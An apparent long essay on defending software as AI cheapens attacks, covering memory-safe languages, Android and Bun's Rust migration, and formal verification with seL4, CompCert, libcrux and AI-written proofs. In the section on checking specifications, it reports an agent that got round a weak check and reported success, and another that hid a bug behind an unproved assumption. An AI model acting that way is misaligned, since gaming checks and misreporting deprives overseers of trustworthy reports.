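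In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of two searchers, a better bug-finder raises the effort of both sides, while a memory-safe language lowers N, the number of flaws. In the earlier example, there are ten flaws and each side finds two, so the attacker can expect 1.6 zero-days. If seven of the ten are memory errors, a safe language leaves only three flaws. If each side still finds two, the defender covers most of them, and the attacker can expect about 0.7 zero-days.

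### Two kinds of memory error

Most operating systems and many shared libraries are in C, a language that leaves it to the programmer to know which memory addresses are valid. These lines contain both of the common errors:

```c
char packet[3] = {'A', 'B', 'C'};
char c = packet[i];       /* past the end if i is 3 or more */

char *key = malloc(16);   /* reserve 16 bytes */
free(key);                /* release them */
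key[0] = 'X';             /* write to them anyway */
```

Positions in the packet start at 0, so if i is 3, the program reads whatever comes next in memory. Heartbleed was an error of this type. The server sent back as many bytes as the sender said the message contained, even if the message was much shorter. In the second example, another part of the program may already be using the released memory. An attacker who can influence what is stored there may be able to take control of the program.

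Wallach's *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* gives an example of a flaw that takes no skill to exploit. A short C program copies whatever the user types into an eight-byte space, compares it with a password and sets a variable called "success" if they match, which produces a welcome message. Anything longer than eight bytes spills over into that variable, so a long enough wrong password also produces the message. The right password is itself one byte too long for the space, because C adds a zero to mark the end of a text.

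### How Rust rules them out

Rust is a language for the same low-level work as C. Every piece of data has exactly one owner, usually a variable. When the owner goes out of use, the program releases the memory automatically, so the programmer can't forget to do it or do it twice. Other parts of the program can borrow the data, but the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects any code that could use the data after its release:

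```rust
let key = vec![0u8; 16];   // reserve 16 bytes
drop(key);                 // release them
println!("{}", key[0]);    // the compiler rejects this line
```

Rust also allows a piece of data to have either many readers or one writer at a time, but not both. Without this rule, a table that outgrows its space could move elsewhere in memory while another part of the program still held the old address. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, had bugs of this kind in its networking code before its developers moved it to Rust.

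The compiler often can't know in advance how large i will be, so Rust checks that it is within bounds while the program runs. *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?* (Cable, 2026) gives the example of a three-byte packet. Positions start at 0, so position 3 is past the end. Requesting it through Rust's `get` function returns `None`, and the programmer has to decide what a missing byte means. Ordinary indexing stops the program instead, so an attacker may still be able to crash it but can't read the memory next to the packet.

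Some code can't work within these rules, for instance because it controls hardware or calls a library written in C. Programmers put it in a block marked "unsafe", where they can use raw addresses and are responsible for getting them right. Most of Rust's other checks still apply there. Reviewers can search for "unsafe" and concentrate on those blocks, whereas in C any line might contain a memory error.

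### Android's record

Google began moving new Android code to memory-safe languages around 2019. The figures below come from Google (2022), Google (2024) and Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*:

| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Share of Android's flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected in September) | 24% |
| 2025 | not given | below 20% |

The number rose slightly in 2023, interrupting the decline. Google also hardened its older C and C++ code over the same period, and Cable notes that Google warns against inferring causation from the correlation.

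The memory-safety figures alone make Android's overall improvement look larger than it was. If the shares and counts cover the same flaws, Android's total fell by about half, from about 293 flaws in 2019 to 150 in 2024, while memory-safety flaws fell by about five sixths. Flaws of other kinds rose from about 70 to about 114. Memory-safe languages probably didn't cause that rise, since Android kept growing and researchers may have turned their attention to other kinds of flaws.

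Vander Stoep estimates that Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for C and C++. The Rust figure is based on one flaw in about five million lines, a buffer overflow in an image library called CrabbyAVIF, which Google caught before release. Android's memory allocator would have made the flaw impossible to exploit anyway, because it surrounds large blocks of memory with regions the program can't access.

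A rate based on one flaw is very uncertain, and the true rate could easily be five times higher. Most of the Rust code is also less than three years old, so people may have found only half of its flaws. Correcting for both would give about 2 flaws per million lines. The figure for C and C++ looks high, at ten times the density that Veracode reported for flaws of every kind. Even if we divide it by ten, Rust's corrected rate is still about fifty times lower.

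Unsafe blocks make up about 4% of Android's Rust code. If they were as error-prone as C, Android's five million lines of Rust would contain about 200 memory-safety flaws. One known flaw is therefore reassuring, even if many remain undiscovered.

Developers also seem to have gained from the switch to Rust. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and Google rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Teams may have chosen Rust for the projects that suited it best, so the language may not account for all of the improvement. Still, people are much more likely to adopt a defense that doesn't slow them down.

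### Why the total fell without a rewrite

Google left most of Android's old code in C and C++. Its argument for doing so is that flaws decay: people keep finding and fixing them, so most of those that remain are in recent code. If the average flaw survives for λ years, the share left after t years is

e^(−t ÷ λ)

With Android's average vulnerability lifetime of 2.5 years, five-year-old code has about 1/7.4 (1/e²) of the vulnerability density of new code. In a broader study of free software, which Google cites, the density falls only by a factor of 3.4, which corresponds to an average lifetime of about four years. The half-life is 0.69 times the average lifetime, so it is about 1.7 years for Android and 2.8 years in the broader study.

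Suppose a program has 1,000 memory flaws with a half-life of two years, and developers add about 293 a year, just enough to replace those that people fix. One team writes all new code in Rust and leaves the old code alone. Another rewrites half of the old code in Rust but keeps adding new code in C at the same rate:

| Years later | New code in Rust, old code left alone | Half the old code rewritten, new code in C |
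|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 2 | 500 | 750 |
| 4 | 250 | 875 |
| 10 | 31 | 984 |

The second team starts with a big improvement but later loses nearly all of it. Google's simulation assumed that the code doubles in size every six years and that the switch takes ten years. In the simulation, memory flaws still fell sharply, even though the amount of unsafe code grew.

### Whether old code is still safe to leave alone

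The decay in this argument is measured from the flaws people found, so it depends on how they searched. Any flaws that the available methods can't find don't decay at all. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 flaws have a half-life of one year and that nobody can find the other 200. After five years, 25 of the 800 would remain, along with all 200 of the others. The number of new reports would have declined smoothly toward zero, even though 225 flaws were still there.

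AI models have now found flaws that had been in OpenBSD, OpenSSL and Chrome for between 13 and 27 years. These few examples aren't enough to estimate how many old flaws remain, but they show that old code isn't necessarily safe. Most systems also contain far more old code than new code. By Google's best estimate of how flaw density falls as code ages, ten million lines of five-year-old code still contain more flaws than one million lines of new code.

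Android fixes also surged in the autumn of 2026. *2026年11月のAndroidセキュリティ情報、216件の脆弱性* (窓の杜, 2026) reports that Google fixed 216 flaws in November, up from 25 in October, and that 23 of the 216 were critical. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the worst allowed attackers to run code on a phone without the user doing anything. If most of the 216 were memory errors in old C and C++ code, the earlier half-life was much too optimistic, but if most were logic errors, the decay argument still holds. A breakdown of the flaws by type and age would show which is the case.

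The case for writing new code in memory-safe languages doesn't depend on the answer, because code written in Rust adds almost no memory flaws. But the advice to leave old code alone is now doubtful. AI could even shorten the half-life of old flaws by helping defenders fix them sooner, but each fix has to reach users before attackers exploit the flaw, a problem that safe languages avoid.

### The price of moving old code

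ReversingLabs reports that in 2024 two Google researchers, Rebert and Kern, still considered a large-scale rewrite of C++ code "very difficult". Wallach, who manages DARPA's TRACTOR program, cites one industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. TRACTOR aims to translate C into Rust automatically. DARPA announced it in July 2024, and six teams began work in June 2025, with approaches ranging from machine learning to programming-language theory. The early results Wallach reports come from small, purpose-written test programs, and he considers it too soon to pick a winner.

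Code translated into Rust can still be unsafe. Wallach shows a one-line greeting program that an older tool, c2rust, turned into several dozen lines of Rust, with the essential part inside an unsafe block. The translation faithfully reproduced the original's behavior, including what happens when the user gives no name. A good programmer would have fixed that, but any fix changes what the program does, so a translator has to decide which behaviors are mistakes and which ones users depend on. Many old programs have neither a written specification nor thorough tests to settle this.

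Testing each translated function separately isn't enough either. *ENCRUST* (2026) points out that they can all compile and pass their own tests while the assembled program still fails, because the functions share data and assumptions.

Bun's move to Rust shows how far the cost can fall when good tests exist. Its old code was in Zig, a language in which, as in C, programmers manage memory themselves. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how one engineer used Anthropic's models to translate 535,496 lines in 11 days:

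1. The engineer and a model wrote a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, and other copies of the model worked out how long each piece of data had to live.
2. Up to 64 copies of the model then translated 1,448 files. For each one, two further copies reviewed the result with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong.
3. More copies worked through about 16,000 compiler errors.
4. They then fixed failing tests until the entire test suite passed on every platform, without skipping or deleting any test.

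The models cost about $165,000, or 31 cents a line, which is more than 3,000 times cheaper than the industry estimate of $1,000 a line. That comparison exaggerates the savings. The estimate implies a cost of $535 million, but Sumner thinks three engineers could have done the job by hand in a year, which might cost about a million dollars. Bun was a much easier case than the average the estimate describes. Its tests were in TypeScript, so they worked unchanged on the new version, and they made over a million individual checks. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

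### Errors that a rewrite introduces

Sumner reports 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the original program performed an action inside an assertion, a check that a condition holds. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that disappears from release builds, so the action disappeared too, and the program worked in test builds but not when released.

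Another regression could have mattered for security. When given a certain kind of text with an odd number of bytes, the old version of Bun ignored the last byte, but the new one crashed. Anyone able to send text to a server running Bun might have been able to crash it this way. But Rust also limited the harm from an old mistake. The translation had carried over an error that could write one place past the end of a list, and an incorrect size limit made the error easier to reach. Rust's bounds check stopped the program before the write happened, whereas the Linux and macOS versions of the original had no such check.

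About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in unsafe blocks, much of it where Rust meets C or C++ libraries. Before the release, a reviewing model caught a case at one of these boundaries where Rust would have released memory that a C library was still using. The compiler had accepted the code. Sumner's team has since put Bun through 11 rounds of AI security review and fuzzed its parsers about 100 billion times. The new version introduced 19 regressions but fixes 128 bugs that still occur in the old one, many of them unrelated to security.

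The rewrite of the GNU core utilities, the basic Unix commands for copying, moving and deleting files, went less well. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, made a Rust version the default in 2025 and commissioned an audit from the security firm Zellic. *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (Coopersmith, 2026) reports 73 findings from the first round, including seven critical ones. The total reached 113, of which 44 received public vulnerability identifiers. Canonical says the vast majority are now fixed, but *uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026) notes that Ubuntu 26.04 kept the C versions of cp, mv and rm.

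The reason was a type of race condition. A command checks that a file is safe to delete, and then deletes it. If an attacker replaces the file with a link to another one between those two steps, an administrator running the command may delete the wrong file. Rust's memory-safety checks don't prevent this, because every memory access in the process can be valid.

Arthur points out in *What 44 CVEs Tell You About Rust's Safety Boundary* that Rust's ownership checks caught none of the 44 flaws. That was bound to be true, since the compiler would have rejected any flaw it could catch before the audit. A similar audit of the C versions would be a more useful comparison. Even so, the result suggests that old code can contain fixes that a rewrite loses. People developed the Rust commands over years, so haste doesn't explain the flaws. A fast AI translation that stays close to the original, as Bun's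 did, may keep more of those fixes than a rewrite from scratch.

### Cheap attacks and durable defenses

Cheaper attacks have strengthened the economic argument for memory safety. In *With $1 Cyberattacks on the Rise, Durable Defenses Pay Off*, NYU summarizes the views of its computer scientists Justin Cappos and Evan Johnson. They argue that neither restricting AI models nor automated patching is enough by itself to counter attacks that cost less than a dollar. They think the lasting remedy is to build software with memory-safe languages, sandboxing and formal verification from the start.

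David Weston, who leads AI security at Microsoft, made a similar case in a keynote at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. IANS's *MSFT Agentic Security Lead Says AI Is Making Critical Vulnerabilities Less Rare* (2026) reports his claim that defenders long relied on serious flaws being rare and no longer can. Microsoft was seeing nine times as many vulnerabilities as in March. Weston thinks defenders will lose if they answer each flaw with a patch, because attackers don't face audits, compliance rules or cautious release schedules. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft looks beyond faster patching to safer software in the AI era* (2026) reports that he wants companies to use the time AI saves their engineers to move code to languages such as Rust.

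Black Kite reports another finding from the conference, that researchers produced working demonstrations for 182 of about 200 flaws in the Linux kernel at an average cost of $3.61 each. A demonstration isn't a complete attack, but at that price an attacker can afford to try every flaw that a patch reveals.

Suppose a library has ten memory flaws a year and each costs $20,000 to assess, repair and distribute. A rewrite that costs $1 million pays for itself in five years. If people start finding nine times as many flaws, it pays for itself in less than seven months, and AI translation may also lower the cost of the rewrite. This calculation assumes that the higher rate lasts. Weston says he doesn't know whether it will, and if the surge comes from a backlog that defenders can clear, much of the saving disappears. The calculation also leaves out the damage from break-ins, and including it would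 make the rewrite more attractive.

Cable adds that nearly all the flaws AI models find belong to familiar types. A defense against a whole type therefore protects against flaws that only a future model could find. This seems right for memory errors, and no bug-finder has this advantage. But owners will still need fast patching as long as any unsafe code remains in use, and neither Weston nor Cappos and Johnson have shown otherwise.

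### What memory safety leaves open

Memory safety would have stopped Heartbleed, but it did not stop the Log4j flaw, because Log4j was already written in Java, a memory-safe language. The flaw let an attacker submit text that made a program load and run code from elsewhere, through a feature that worked as designed.

A safe language also doesn't prevent authorization errors, such as letting employees see records they shouldn't. Cable says his company's customers increasingly find these errors in AI-written code, where an authorization check looks reasonable but breaks a business rule that nobody gave the model. Rust doesn't prevent attacks such as Spectre, which extract secrets by exploiting how a processor guesses its next instructions. And a program that stops safely can still cause an outage, as it did at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025, when Rust code halted because an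 expected value was missing.

Memory errors remain an unusually valuable class of flaws to remove. They account for roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in large C and C++ programs. Google estimates that they make up 75% of the flaws in zero-day exploits, according to ITPro's *Inside Google's “promising and pragmatic” approach to fixing software development's memory safety*. These figures are shares of known flaws, and are weak evidence of how easily attackers could switch to other kinds.

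The slowest part is reaching existing machines. MIT's *Memory safety is at a tipping point* (2025) quotes Hamed Okhravi, a security researcher at its Lincoln Laboratory, who with 20 colleagues expects universal adoption to take decades. He thinks the most important parts of a fighter jet could be memory-safe within about five years. That forecast came before Bun's 11-day port, so it may overestimate how long translation takes. But even with faster translation, flight controllers would still need to be certified, and hospital scanners whose manufacturers have gone out of business would still need to be replaced.

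Hardware can protect some old C code without a rewrite. Apple's newer chips attach a small tag to each block of memory and to each pointer that may use it, and halt the program if the two don't match. Since there are only 16 possible tags, a bad pointer may sometimes match by chance. Owners of older machines also have to buy new ones to get this protection.

### The verdict on removing whole classes

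Removing a class of flaws is a better criterion than overlap or speed of repair, because a flaw that doesn't exist can't be rediscovered and needs no patch. Memory-safe languages meet this criterion well in new code. Their main weakness is the time it takes to replace old code, during which attackers can still exploit the flaws in whatever remains.

Memory-safe languages help attackers only a little. Criminals can write more reliable malware in Rust, and the makers of the BlackCat ransomware used it, but the language gives them no new way into other people's computers. A public rewrite of a program in a memory-safe language is more useful to them, because its list of fixed bugs can reveal flaws in the old version that many people still run. Software makers should therefore treat such a release as a security update and move users to it quickly.

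Whether to rewrite old code in a memory-safe language depends on how many memory flaws the rewrite would remove and how many other flaws it would add. The best place to start is with parsers, the parts of a program that read files and messages from outside. Wallach says that hand-written parsers in C and C++ are arguably the source of 80% of published vulnerabilities. Chrome's developers have replaced their parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions. A file-deletion command that has been carefully repaired for decades is a much weaker candidate, because it may have few memory errors left, and a rewrite that introduces a race condition could help attackers more than defenders.

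## Proving that software meets its specification

A defense is durable if it still holds against attackers far more capable than today's. Proving that a program lacks a certain flaw is durable in this sense, because extra machines can't help an attacker find a flaw that isn't there. Searching for flaws isn't durable, because an attacker with enough machines can still find what the defender missed.

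Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking the proof, that a program meets a written specification. A memory-safe language also removes flaws permanently, but only the kinds its designers had in mind. A proof covers only what the specification states, but the specification can include any property that someone can write down precisely, such as "only the owner of an account can read its messages".

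### How verification works

This function checks a password:

```python
def check(guess, password):
    if len(guess) != len(password):
        return False
    for i in range(len(password)):
        if guess[i] != password[i]:
            return False
    return True
```

The specification of `check` could be that, for every guess and every password, it returns True exactly when the two are the same. Tests can try only some of the guesses, but a proof covers all of them. The proof shows that whenever the loop reaches position i, the first i characters match. This is true at the start because no characters need to match yet. If it is true at one position and the next characters match, it is true at the next position. So if the loop finishes, every character matches, and the function correctly returns True. It returns False only if the lengths differ or the characters at some position differ.

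People write such proofs in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. This means nobody has to trust the proof's author, which is useful when the author is an AI model. People still have to trust the checker, the mathematical description of the programming language, the compiler and the processor. They also have to trust that the specification describes what they want.

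### A correct program that leaks the password

The function above meets its specification but is still insecure. It stops at the first wrong character, so a guess takes slightly longer to fail when more of its first characters are correct. If the password is eight lowercase letters, someone guessing blindly may need up to 209 billion attempts, but an attacker who can measure the delay can find the letters one by one in at most 208 attempts.

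The proof is correct, but the specification omitted running time. A better specification would require the function to take equally long for every wrong guess of the right length. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) gives a more obvious example, a service specified to read a line of input and execute it. Engineers could prove that the service meets this specification, yet anyone who could reach it could run any command.

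### seL4 and CompCert

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls the machine and keeps other programs apart. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the original version had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and was 200,000 lines long. The project took about 25 person-years. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), 11 of those went to the proof and nine to the tools it needed.

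The proof shows that the C code does only what the specification allows. If the proof's assumptions hold, no request from another program can crash the kernel, make it follow an invalid pointer or trap it in an endless loop. The team later proved that the kernel can stop programs from reading or changing each other's data, and that the compiled version behaves as the C code does.

Proving the kernel correct was also a good way to find bugs. Testing and early use had uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and the proof work uncovered another 144. Many were simple slips, such as typing errors. But re-verifying the kernel after a change took a lot of work. One early change affected less than 5% of the code, and re-verification took about a person-year.

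CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code does. This matters for security because a faulty compiler can put a flaw into a correct program. In 2011, researchers tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, looked for results that differed, and reported 325 bugs in total.

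A few of those bugs were in CompCert, but none were in the verified parts. Some were in the stage that first reads the source code, which the proof didn't yet cover. Others came from an incomplete description of the processor, which allowed numbers too large for the instruction that held them. Fisher and colleagues report that the researchers used about six years of processor time trying to make CompCert produce wrong code.

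The location of CompCert's bugs is much better evidence than the number of bugs per compiler, which is skewed because the researchers put most of their effort into two popular compilers, GCC and LLVM. Csmith mainly tests the middle stages of a compiler, where CompCert's proof applied, and it found bugs there in every other compiler tested. As of 2025, according to the National Academies, nobody had found a bug in CompCert's verified parts.

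### Attacking a verified drone

A test with human attackers is more relevant than one with random programs, because the attackers are trying to break in. HACMS, a program that DARPA ran in the 2010s, hired professional penetration testers to attack vehicles before and after researchers rebuilt their software. Each time, the testers had six weeks, the source code and all the documents. They had to attack remotely, and DARPA assumed that the hardware was correct.

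At the start, the testers found serious flaws in every vehicle. They could connect to a small quadcopter in flight, cut off its operator and fly it themselves. The researchers then rewrote most of its software, mainly in languages that rule out memory errors, and proved that it ignores any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials. After 16 months, the testers tried again and failed to get in.

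In the next round, the researchers put an ordinary Linux system on the quadcopter to run its camera, with seL4 separating it from the flight controls. They did much the same on a Boeing helicopter big enough to carry two pilots. This time the testers started with full administrative control of the Linux system. They destroyed the camera software during a quadcopter flight, but in six weeks they could not break out of the Linux system or disrupt the flying.

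This is impressive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the proofs. The original quadcopter had no security, and the researchers also redesigned it and added authentication, which would have helped even without proofs. Two of the three people who reported the results worked at DARPA. The attackers' failure over six weeks is also weak evidence about how the quadcopter would fare against far more capable attackers. Repeating the exercise with the AI models of 2026 would be a much better test of durability.

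### Where verified systems still fail

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Of the 16 bugs they found, 11 were in the shim layer (the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk), three were in the verification tools and two were in the specifications. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered, although they searched specifically for protocol bugs and mature unverified systems have many.

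One of the shim bugs let a user inject commands. If a user requested data whose name contained a line break followed by the text of a second request, the server treated that text as a separate command and afterward gave users wrong answers. A bug in one of the verification tools was arguably worse, because interrupting the tool at the wrong moment could make it accept an incorrect program.

The faulty connecting parts typically had only a few hundred lines of code, which helps both attackers and defenders know where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for those parts that detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

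### The dispute over libcrux

In February 2026, a dispute began over libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library made by the company Cryspen, after Symbolic Software, which audits cryptography, had published five vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, replied for Cryspen that bugs usually appear in unverified code and that nobody had yet found one in the verified code.

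Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", reported three more bugs in reply. One was in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard way to agree on secret keys that should resist quantum computers. ML-KEM compresses numbers before sending them. To restore one, a program divides by a power of two, first adding half the divisor so that the result rounds correctly. The specification always added 1,664, the right amount for a different step, so with a divisor of 2 it turned a zero into 832.

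The Rust code that people run did this correctly, but the specification did not, so an attempt to prove that they matched would have failed and exposed the mistake. The mistake went unnoticed for 18 months because nobody had finished the proof. Symbolic Software argues that even a finished proof would only have shown that the code matched the wrong definition, but that can't be right for this bug, because the code didn't match it.

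Another bug was in a proof, which stated that certain 12-bit numbers always fit into one bit. A checker would have rejected this statement, but by default the library's build system accepts slow proofs without checking them. Symbolic Software found no automated job that changed this setting. The documentation listed the affected module as fully verified, and Bhargavan had written that every change to the code must pass verification again.

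Symbolic Software (2026) soon reported two places where Cryspen's signature-checking code violated the standard, and Cryspen fixed them by early March. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) brings the total to 13 vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

Both companies have a commercial interest, and Symbolic Software later released a library that competes with one of Cryspen's. But Symbolic Software's claims about the specification and the build settings are damaging and easy to check. Bhargavan's statement is true only in a narrow sense. In the three original examples, the running code was correct and the mistakes were in the proofs and specifications, but users were still relying on proofs that nobody had completed.

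HACL*, an older library that Bhargavan helped build, has a better and longer record. Firefox and Linux use code from it. Bhargavan reports that in nine years its developers found errors in the specifications twice, while users more often found bugs in 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. The verified part generates about 135,000 lines of code.

### When the processor breaks the assumptions

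A proof can also fail in practice even when it contains no mistakes. To save time, a processor guesses what a program will do next and starts on it early. It may read beyond the end of a list before it has finished checking that the position is within the list. When the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in its cache, a small, fast memory. The Spectre attack uses careful timing to recover secrets from these traces. Memory-safe languages can't prevent it either.

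Most proofs about software assume that work the processor discards leaves no trace. The seL4 team's proof that the kernel can keep programs from reading each other's data is older than Spectre. The proof is still valid, but it describes a simpler processor than the ones people own. Wallach has suggested an instruction that would give the processor a list's length so that it could cancel a guess that goes past the end, but this requires new chips.

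Compilers can break assumptions too. A programmer can write the password check so that it always takes the same time, but a compiler may optimize it into a version whose running time varies. Bhargavan says this affects libcrux, and that Cryspen does not prove the compiled code free of timing leaks.

Greater capability therefore still helps an attacker against verified software, but the attacker has to target the assumptions behind the proof. Spectre shows that some of these assumptions can fail everywhere at once.

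### Proofs written by AI

Cost used to be the main argument against formal verification, but AI agents reduced it sharply in 2026. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching at MIT. It has 6,657 lines of code and runs on several processor cores at once, which makes proofs much harder. The agents wrote most of a proof of about 1.6 million lines. The work took 102 days, including the design of the method, and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official mathematical description of the processor.

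If a year of an expert's time costs $200,000, the 20 person-years spent on seL4's proof and tools cost $4 million, or about $460 per line of C. If the xv6 proof's two authors worked on it full time, their labor cost about $17 per line. The agents' subscriptions added less than $3,000, or 45 cents per line, plus the cost of cloud machines. The xv6 proof was therefore about 27 times cheaper per line. The comparison is rough because the two proofs cover different properties, but *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software that agents wrote and verified, reports a similar saving of 20 to 40 times.

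Other estimates are higher. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) calculates that seL4's proofs would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million in AI model fees, or $90 to $180 a line. This estimate multiplies the number of steps to prove by the average price of solving a benchmark problem, but many steps in a real proof are probably easier than the benchmark problems.

General-purpose coding agents can write these proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that an ordinary coding agent got better results than elaborate systems built for proving. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026), researchers guided Claude through a proof about a compiler without writing any of it themselves.

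Finishing a whole project is much harder than proving most of it. *Vero* (2026) tested whether models could write and verify complete software projects. Increasing GPT-5.5's reasoning effort tripled the cost and raised the share of specifications it met from 65% to 87%. The number of projects it finished rose from 2 to 27, at $106 each. The number of finished projects matters more for security, because an attacker can use whatever part remains unproved.

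Fisher and colleagues advised against verifying existing programs, since it is easier to write the code and the proof together. That advice may be out of date, because xv6 was not designed with verification in mind, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little in it besides fixing the bugs.

### Who checks the specification

A proof checker catches an AI model's mistakes in the proof but not in the specification. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

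*The Prover Is the Judge* describes a real case of this. An agent wrote code for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, and swapped two fields in the step that creates the encryption keys. Every proof succeeded, and the mistake appeared only when the program tried to exchange an encrypted message with OpenSSH, the standard implementation. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

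Something similar happened with xv6, where an agent couldn't prove one function correct because of a bug it hadn't noticed. The agent changed the code and added an unproved assumption that hid the problem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich guard against this with an automatic job that lists every assumption behind the final theorem.

They also left little for people to check. Agents wrote thousands of intermediate specifications, but a mistake in one would either make the final proof fail or not matter. People need to read only the final theorem and the description of the machine. Roughly, the theorem is that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system prints that or one of a few listed error messages. Readers can see gaps in the theorem. It doesn't rule out one program spying on another, and a computer that never printed anything would satisfy it.

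Kaashoek and Zeldovich checked their description of the machine by running tests on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, then proving that the description allowed each result. Anyone who writes a specification can test it in a similar way. For instance, using the ML-KEM specification to restore a zero would have revealed the wrong constant immediately.

Letting agents write everything is riskier. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026), agents turn a plain-language request into a specification, a program and a proof. A misunderstanding of the request could end up in all three, and the proof would still succeed. *SpecAgent* (2026) generates specifications for existing programs in about 28 minutes each, while people took five months to specify and verify one parser for security certificates. The comparison is fair only if the programs were of similar size.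 A specification based on existing code may also just describe the code's bugs.

### Solvers help both sides

Much of the automation in verification comes from solvers. A solver takes a set of conditions and either finds values that meet all of them or shows that no such values exist. Symbolic execution produces such conditions by running a program with unknowns in place of real inputs and recording what must be true for the program to take each path.

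Suppose a program has room for 256 records of 16 bytes each. It reads a record count, n, from a message and rejects the message if n × 16 is more than 4,096. A developer uses a solver to check whether any n above 256 passes this test. The solver returns 268,435,456, because multiplying that number by 16 gives 2^32, which wraps around to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The developer can use this result to fix the bug, but an attacker who runs the same solver can use it to start building an exploit.

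If the developer changes the check to reject any n above 256 and runs the solver again, it shows that no such number exists. That result doesn't help an attacker, except perhaps by showing that they should look for a flaw elsewhere.

So the technique helps both sides, but the finished proof helps only the defender. Attackers may benefit from the technique sooner, because they can stop at the first input that works, while the defender has to rule out every one. Mayhem, the system that won DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016, used symbolic execution to build exploits. Solvers have also improved quickly. Fisher and colleagues report that, on one set of 80 problems, the best solver of 2011 was 25 times as fast as the best of 2002.

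Work on a proof can reveal bugs before the proof is finished, so it has the same problems as other ways of finding bugs. If someone other than the developers had tried to verify xv6, they could have kept its 11 bugs secret. A team that starts to verify software already in use should therefore be ready to fix bugs from the first day.

### The verdict on strength against better attackers

Durability is a good criterion, and a finished proof meets it better than any other defense covered so far. But that durability extends only to the proved property under the proof's assumptions, not to the whole product. The verification company Galois goes too far in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* when it calls proving a system correct "the last patch you need", since HACL* and libcrux have both needed patches.

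Proofs have been worth their cost for components that are small, change rarely and protect a great deal. Good candidates are kernels, cryptographic code, parsers, and the programs that decide who can access what. Amazon's cloud business replaced its access-control program with a verified one in 2024. The National Academies report that the new program answers more than a billion requests a second, three times as fast as the old one. Even seL4's cost of $460 a line would be small when spread over that many requests.

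A full proof makes little sense for a whole browser or office program, because such programs change every week and nobody could write down everything they should and shouldn't do. Their developers can still prove weaker properties automatically. Facebook's Infer tool, for example, checks each change to the company's apps for a few common errors in under ten minutes.

AI will probably extend full proofs to larger programs and ones that change more often, since agents can redo the proof after each change. AI helps much less when people can't agree on what the program should do. The length of a component's specification may soon be a better test of whether it's worth verifying than the length of its code. If the people who depend on the component can't read the final theorem and recognize what they wanted, proving it with less effort won't make them much safer.

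## Who can use the tool, and who gets it first

A tool that works equally well for both sides can still help defenders more if they have something attackers lack, such as the source code, the power to change the system, earlier access to the tool, or the money and staff to use it. For example, a hospital and a criminal gang can run the same bug-finder, but only the hospital can repair its own network.

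Some of these advantages last longer than others. Private access to source code matters less than it used to, since anyone can read open-source programs, and Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for Windows without Microsoft's code. The power to change a system lasts longer, because only the owner can install a fix, take a server off the internet or replace an old parser. Owners also know what normal activity on their network looks like, while an intruder has to guess. Google has more money and staff than nearly any attacker, but a village clinic has less of both than a well-funded gang. Earlier access is the only advantage a tool's maker can give defenders, and it ends when somebody else releases an equally good tool.

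### Published attack tools

Security researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether to publish tools for breaking into computers. Metasploit, a free collection of exploits, came out in 2003. Mimikatz, which Benjamin Delpy released in 2011, extracts passwords from the memory of a Windows computer that someone has already broken into. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product from 2012, lets a tester control many compromised machines at once and imitate a real intruder.

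Supporters of publication say defenders can't know whether their protections work until somebody attacks them. A working demonstration also makes it harder for a software maker to dismiss a flaw. Delpy told Microsoft that Windows kept passwords in a recoverable form, but the company did not treat this as a serious flaw. After Mimikatz became popular, Microsoft turned off this password storage by default in Windows 8.1.

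Critics reply that criminals get free, well-maintained software. In 2017, four years after Windows 8.1 came out, NotPetya spread through company networks using the leaked EternalBlue exploit and code based on Mimikatz. Ransomware gangs have long used pirated copies of Cobalt Strike.

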